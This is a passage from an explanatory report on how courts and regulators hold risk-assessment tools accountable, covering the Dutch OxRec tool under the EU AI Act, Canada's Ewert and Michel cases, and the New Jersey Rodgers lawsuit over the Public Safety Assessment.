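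The Dutch Inspectorate thought that OxRec at first sight met the definition of a banned system, because it uses profiling to predict whether people will commit crimes. But the officer makes the final risk assessment and does not base it solely on profiling. The Inspectorate therefore placed OxRec in the Act's high-risk category, which includes tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending. High-risk systems are legal only under strict conditions.

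This classification is open to two objections. First, the Inspectorate examined the officer's assessment, whereas the Court in SCHUFA examined the score itself. OxRec's percentage comes entirely from its 13 inputs, and some of them, such as marital status and income, have no direct link to any crime. Second, the exception's wording fits an investigation into a particular crime better than a forecast about someone's future, although the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as covering reoffending too.

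The classification also depends on a human contribution. The Inspectorate doubted that contribution because the service's training and software could steer officers toward OxRec's result. The same software could be legal at one agency and illegal at another, depending on how staff use it.

The Act is stricter about social scoring, which means rating people on their social behavior or personal characteristics and then treating them unfairly as a result. The ban on social scoring does not contain the word "solely." According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, it can apply even when an official adds a human assessment, as long as the AI's score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision. An official's involvement therefore gives a crime prediction tool more legal protection than it would give a social scoring system.

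### Is a simple formula AI?

The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec is not AI, in which case none of these AI Act rules would apply. It argued that the tool does not keep learning or adjust itself during use. The Inspectorate replied that the Act defines AI as a system that "may" adapt after deployment, so a system does not have to adapt to count as AI.

The harder part of the definition is that an AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate an output. OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an event over time. A computer derived the weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offenses were known. The Inspectorate considered this a form of machine learning. It did not classify the service's three tools for sexual offenses as AI, because people wrote their scoring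 rules.

On the Inspectorate's reasoning, the invented points table would not be AI if a committee had studied old records and decided that four or more convictions deserve 4 points. It would be AI if a computer had analyzed the same records and set the weight at 3.8, even though the two versions would rank people in almost the same order.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), find the Inspectorate's conclusion about OxRec defensible but too confident. One argument against the conclusion is that the researchers chose the variables and how they could combine, so the computer only estimated the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can identify young people with many convictions as a distinct group without researchers specifying it. However, computer scientists routinely describe some equally simple methods, such as those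 in spam filters, as machine learning. Whether people call a method statistics or AI depends partly on their discipline and on whether they want to explain something or predict it, and OxRec is meant to predict.

Bijlsma and colleagues are less persuaded by the Inspectorate's treatment of the other three tools. They think the exemption for rules written by people was meant for simple operations, such as filtering a customer database, and these tools also came out of statistical research. A broad definition of AI could bring ordinary statistics in education, finance and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one could leave out scores that affect people's liberty, in a field the Act lists as high-risk. The Court of Justice will ultimately decide, because the Commission guidelines the Inspectorate relied on do not bind the courts.

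An agency could have an incentive to avoid the EU AI Act's requirements by replacing a statistically estimated formula with a cruder points table. Data protection law would still apply, because it covers automated processing whether or not the software is AI.

### What oversight has to involve

The AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between its provider and the deployer, which uses it. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document and log how the system works, and ensure that it is accurate and secure. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers that are public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights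 before first using it.

The Dutch probation service would probably count as both, because it put the published formula into its own software and decided how officers would use it. It could not then answer a complaint about the software by pointing to an outside provider.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

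- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The law is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but it only requires the provider to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias. Nobody has to show that reviewers actually resist it. A provider might try to comply with an on-screen warning, but Wisconsin's written warnings did not change people's decisions in the American bail experiment. The article also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, but it sets no such rule for a reoffending score.

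*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides this duty between providers and deployers, and concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. The Dutch case supports this conclusion, since the podcast that compared officers' judgment to a coin toss came from the organization using the tool. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when someone understands a system well enough.

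In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies a profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Dutch data protection authority requires reviewers to be able to judge whether the algorithm's result is justified in the particular case. To do that, they must know how the algorithm works and how it influences the final decision. A probation officer who lacks this knowledge fails the test, even with full authority to depart from the score. The Inspectorate cited this standard when it criticized how little the service had explained OxRec to its officers.

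None of this guidance sets a minimum override rate. That is sensible, since an agency could meet one by changing scores at random. But without any measure of results, an agency can write a good policy on human intervention and never find out whether it works. Even a well-trained officer who meets all these criteria would have struggled to notice that the software was using the wrong formula. The Act's requirements on accuracy and testing are more likely than Article 14 to catch that kind of fault.

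### When the rules apply

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. As of December 2026, the dates for reoffending tools are as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | February 2, 2025 |
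| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2, 2025 (weakened in July 2026) |
| High-risk rules for new systems | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for public authorities' older systems | August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly on or after December 2, 2027 |

European law originally required organizations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy." It now requires them to take measures to support that literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

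The Inspectorate gave 2030 as the deadline for OxRec because the probation service had used it since 2018. The transitional rule gives agencies a reason to introduce or redesign tools before December 2027. If the service relaunched a corrected OxRec in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design afterwards, it would have until August 2030 to meet most of the requirements. A significant design change in January 2028 would require it to meet them immediately. The human assessment can already keep a tool like OxRec outside the ban, but the AI Act's detailed standards for that assessment will not apply until the high-risk rules do.

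## Canada and New Jersey: two lawsuits over who answers for a tool

Most of the AI Act's duties for risk tools do not apply yet, so people who believe a tool has harmed them have had to rely on older laws. In Canada, a prisoner sued the prison service for using tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people, and the court held that the service had a duty to check its tools. In New Jersey, a mother sued a tool's developer after a man released before trial allegedly killed her son. The courts held that the tool was not a product, and one added that the judge's discretion made it hard to hold the developer responsible.

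### Jeffrey Ewert's complaint

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, he writes that in 2000 he read the manual for one of the prison service's risk tools and found a warning not to use it on "Aboriginal offenders." He filed a complaint arguing that staff should not use similar tools on them either.

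By the time his case reached trial, he was challenging five tools. The best known is the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which assesses psychopathic personality but is also used by prisons to predict reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide predict violent reoffending. Static-99 estimates the chance of sexual and violent reoffending, and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender helps staff plan treatment. Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested all five on mostly non-Indigenous people. The trial judge found that results from some of the tools had contributed, along with other factors, to decisions about Ewert's security level, temporary absences and whether to recommend parole.

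A tool can work well for one group and badly for another even if the questions are the same for everyone. Suppose it adds points for long periods without work. In a city with plenty of jobs, those points might help identify people who will reoffend. In a remote community with few jobs, almost everyone gets those points, so they raise scores without showing who is more likely to reoffend.

Ewert's PCL-R results were unusual in that two assessments ranked him in the 100th and 98th percentiles for personality traits, such as superficial charm, but only in the 51st and 61st for past behavior. He cites a 2013 study by Mark Olver and colleagues in which the behavior items predicted reoffending and the personality items did not. But the study found the same pattern among non-Indigenous prisoners, so it is a reason to doubt the personality items for everyone rather than evidence of cultural bias.

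The prison service knew about the concern. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) quotes a 2003 email in which an official at headquarters wrote that such tools inflated Indigenous prisoners' risk ratings and added, "I suspect the inmate will win his case." According to the decision, the service said it would get an independent opinion but never did. In 2005 it closed Ewert's complaint because it was reviewing its tools. Federal courts rejected his first legal challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was under way. At his trial in 2015, there was still no evidence that the service had finished the review.

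### A duty to check the tool

Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to keep the information it uses about prisoners accurate, current and complete. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this information includes a finding that someone is likely to reoffend violently, rejecting the government's argument that the duty covered only record-keeping. The government also defended the tools as more objective than staff judgment because scientists can validate them. The Court thought this was all the more reason to require the service to check their accuracy.

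A lower appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that he instead had to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice might require showing that it had some reason to doubt its information. This mattered because even Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, could not say whether any cultural bias was small enough to tolerate. If prisoners had to prove that a tool was wrong, an agency could protect itself by not researching the tool's accuracy.

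The service could have done that research. It had already tested some other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them for that group. The Court also relied on a principle in the same law that prison practices must respect cultural differences and respond to Indigenous people's needs.

Ewert did not need to show that a score had determined any decision about him. The duty applies to information the service uses, even if a human weighs it with other evidence and signs the result. Loomis had a harder task because the Wisconsin court asked whether the score had determined his sentence. That court also required only a written warning that nobody had validated COMPAS locally. Under the Canadian ruling, a warning would not be enough if an agency had ignored credible doubts for years.

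All nine judges rejected Ewert's two constitutional claims. The lack of research had helped him under the statute, but these claims required evidence he didn't have. He argued that using the tools violated his right not to lose liberty or security of the person except in accordance with fundamental justice. To succeed, he had to show that their use on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending, and evidence that they might be less accurate was not enough. He also claimed unequal treatment, but nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment because of such an overestimate.

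The two dissenting judges, Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté, thought the statute covered only facts, such as a person's age or criminal record. In their view, the service would break the law if it recorded a score in the 98th percentile as the 89th, but not if the test itself was poor. They asked how accurate a tool would have to be, and whether the service would need separate studies for Métis people, for women, or for people living on and off reserves. These are hard questions, and the majority did not set a standard. Because the service had done no research on these tools, the Court could find a breach without deciding how much research was enough.

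The Court granted only a declaration, a formal statement that the service had broken the law. It said that the service must study the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners if it wanted to keep using them, and might then have to change or stop their use. The declaration did not overturn any decision about Ewert. To challenge one, he would have to apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. The Court did not order the service to stop using the tools, and it declined to restore the trial judge's order against using them on Ewert. He nevertheless describes the ruling as an order to stop using them until research validates them, and considers their continued use contempt of court.

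### What has happened since the ruling

A 2019 study, summarized in Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals with a History of Sexual Crimes*, later examined 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men whom the authorities had classed as high-risk or high-need. For Static-99R, a revised version of one of the challenged tools, the AUC over ten years was 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men. Its predicted rates of sexual reoffending also matched the actual rates among Indigenous men. The researchers concluded that the evidence was strong enough to justify using it. They concluded the opposite about a related tool, Static-2002R, which overestimated Indigenous men's risk, although that result rested partly on a sample of only 101.

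This is the kind of evidence Ewert had been asking for since 2000, and it supports one of the tools he opposed. It should not settle the matter alone, since one of the researchers, R. Karl Hanson, had helped create Static-99. The study also included only men and did not test the other four tools in the lawsuit. Canada's prison ombudsman, the Correctional Investigator, had recommended that the prison service respond publicly to the ruling and hire outside experts to test all its tools on Indigenous prisoners. The recommendation, reproduced by Indigenous Watchdog, set a target of 2019-2020. The Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) still included a national update on risk assessment of Indigenous prisoners since *Ewert*.

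Checking the tools does not protect prisoners when staff override the tools' results. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the Auditor General described about 20 files in which staff had overridden the Custody Rating Scale, the service's tool for setting security levels, and placed Indigenous prisoners in higher security. None of the files showed that staff had considered the prisoner's Indigenous social history, which the law requires them to do. Staff may have considered it without recording it, in which case nobody can verify that they did.

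Indigenous women have proposed a class action over the same scale. In *Aileen Michel v. The Attorney General of Canada* (Federal Court of Appeal, 2025), they alleged that the scale exaggerates their risk and that the service has known this since 2004. A lower court had refused to let them sue as a group, largely because a warden sets each person's security level after considering many other facts. The court accepted that whether the scale predicted accurately for Indigenous women was a question common to them all, but thought the differences between their cases mattered more. The wardens' discretion therefore made it harder to challenge a tool that the service had used on all of them.

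In March 2025 the appeal court gave Michel one more chance to rewrite the claim and seek approval for a class action. It thought she could arguably show discrimination from the scale's overall effect on Indigenous women, even if wardens had not always followed it. Michel herself had sometimes received a lower security level than the scale indicated. The court did not decide whether the scale discriminates.

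Outside pressure on the service has had limited success more generally. *Departing Correctional Services investigator cites frustration with government inaction* (Hill, 2025) reports that the Correctional Investigator, Ivan Zinger, decided to leave two years early, citing the service's reluctance to deal with systemic problems. However, his final report was mainly about mental health care, not risk tools.

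### The killing of Christian Rodgers

The New Jersey lawsuit was about bail rather than parole or sentencing. In 2017 the state largely replaced money bail with a system in which judges consider scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA, which researchers later tested in Wisconsin.

According to the complaint, police arrested Jules Black on April 5, 2017, for possessing a gun as a convicted felon. A court released him the next day without requiring money bail, allegedly because of a low PSA score. Three days later, Black allegedly murdered 26-year-old Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation, one of its former executives, and two state officials, including Governor Chris Christie, but not the judge. The claims against the officials ended without a ruling on their merits.

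Her case against the foundation relied on product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even one that was made without carelessness. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out signs of danger such as gun possession and sex crimes. New Jersey's product liability law does not define "product," so the courts used a standard legal definition that covers physical goods sold commercially and things distributed and used in a similar way.

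In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit gave two reasons why the PSA was not a product. First, the foundation did not distribute it commercially, a point Rodgers did not contest on appeal. Second, the PSA was a formula for estimating risk, which the court considered information rather than anything like a physical good. The court added that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise free speech concerns. The opinion is not binding precedent, and New Jersey's own Supreme Court had not decided the question.

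The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, had given another reason in *June Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*. The judge wrote that a bail judge's discretion "in every case, creates an obstacle for finding proximate cause," meaning a close enough legal link between a defect and the harm. Bail judges must consider other information and can reject the PSA's recommendation. The appeal court did not rule on this point. The developer, Arnold Ventures, welcomed the trial court's reasoning in *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), quoting the court's statement that the tool "merely informs" the judge.

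That reasoning is fairly persuasive for the defect Rodgers alleged. Black faced a gun charge, so the judge could learn about the gun without the PSA. It would be much less persuasive for a hidden fault like the swapped formulas in the Netherlands, which no judge could have found in the case file.

Even when a tool clearly affects decisions overall, it may be impossible to prove that it changed a particular one. Suppose a score changes 60 of every 1,000 bail decisions, roughly the net effect in the Wisconsin trial. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, there is a 6 percent chance that the score changed any given decision. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the score more likely than not changed the decision, so all 1,000 people could lose, including the 60 whose decisions it changed. Michel's lawsuit may avoid this problem because it concerns the tool's effect on a whole group.

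### Immunity and the liability gap

Rodgers would almost certainly have lost a claim for damages against the bail judge. American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial decisions, even careless or malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Federal appeals courts have generally given parole board members the same protection for decisions to grant, refuse or revoke parole. Members may have less protection for administrative work, such as choosing a risk tool. States can also usually block damages claims in federal court unless they have consented to them.

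This can leave an injured person with nobody to sue successfully. The person who signed the decision is immune, the developer can argue that the signer had the final word, and the agency can point to the signer's independence and the developer's expertise. In Elish's moral crumple zone, a human absorbs the blame for a system. A judge can be blamed in the press this way, but because of immunity does not have to compensate anyone.

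There are good reasons for immunity. A judge who was personally liable for killings by released defendants would have a strong incentive to jail almost everyone. Similarly, if developers had to pay for crimes by people with low scores but not for the needless detention of people with high ones, they could save money by making their tools harsher. Product liability law mainly concerns physical injury, so it might do little for someone who spent an extra year in prison but was not physically hurt.

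For prisoners and defendants, the gap is narrower, because immunity from damages does not prevent a court or board from changing a decision.

| Remedy | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A new sentence or access to the assessment, as Walls won in Kansas | The score's influence can be hard to prove |
| New parole hearing | Release, as Rodríguez won in New York | The wrong score may stay on file |
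| Judicial review | A court can set aside an unlawful decision | It usually deals with one decision at a time |
| Declaration | A finding that the agency broke the law, as Ewert won | It may leave past decisions in place |

These remedies can shorten a wrongful stay in prison, but they usually do not compensate the prisoner for time already lost. They also require the prisoner to know that something is wrong. Nobody affected by the Dutch software fault had reason to appeal on that ground before the inspectors found it. The remedies also could not help Rodgers, who was not a party to the bail hearing.

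The Canadian approach is better at preventing errors because it puts the duty on the institution that chooses the tool and can pay for research. It also lets a court find fault without proof that a particular score caused harm. But it depends on the wording of one Canadian statute, and such a duty can take effect slowly. Ewert won 18 years after he first complained. An American legislature could impose a similar duty on prisons and parole boards without changing judges' immunity.

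### Could a risk tool become a product?

Courts have begun to treat some software as a product. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the company behind a chatbot app (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling does not bind courts in New Jersey, but its distinction could matter for risk tools. A choice to give age more weight than gun possession looks like an idea about risk, while a programming error that applies the wrong formula looks more like a defect.

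A lawsuit over COMPAS would also avoid one of the problems in *Rodgers*, because a company sells COMPAS and keeps its formula secret. The vendor could still argue that a score is only information, and that a judge or parole board made the decision. The second argument is weaker for a chatbot company, because its product deals directly with the user.

A plaintiff could also try an ordinary negligence claim, which would require proof that the developer was careless. Silver, Cotton and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, report that New Jersey courts consistently reject attempts to avoid the product liability statute by framing product claims as negligence. If a risk tool is not a product, that rule arguably should not apply to it. Rodgers did not dispute that her other claims depended on product liability, so the courts never had to decide whether a careless developer could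 be liable in negligence.
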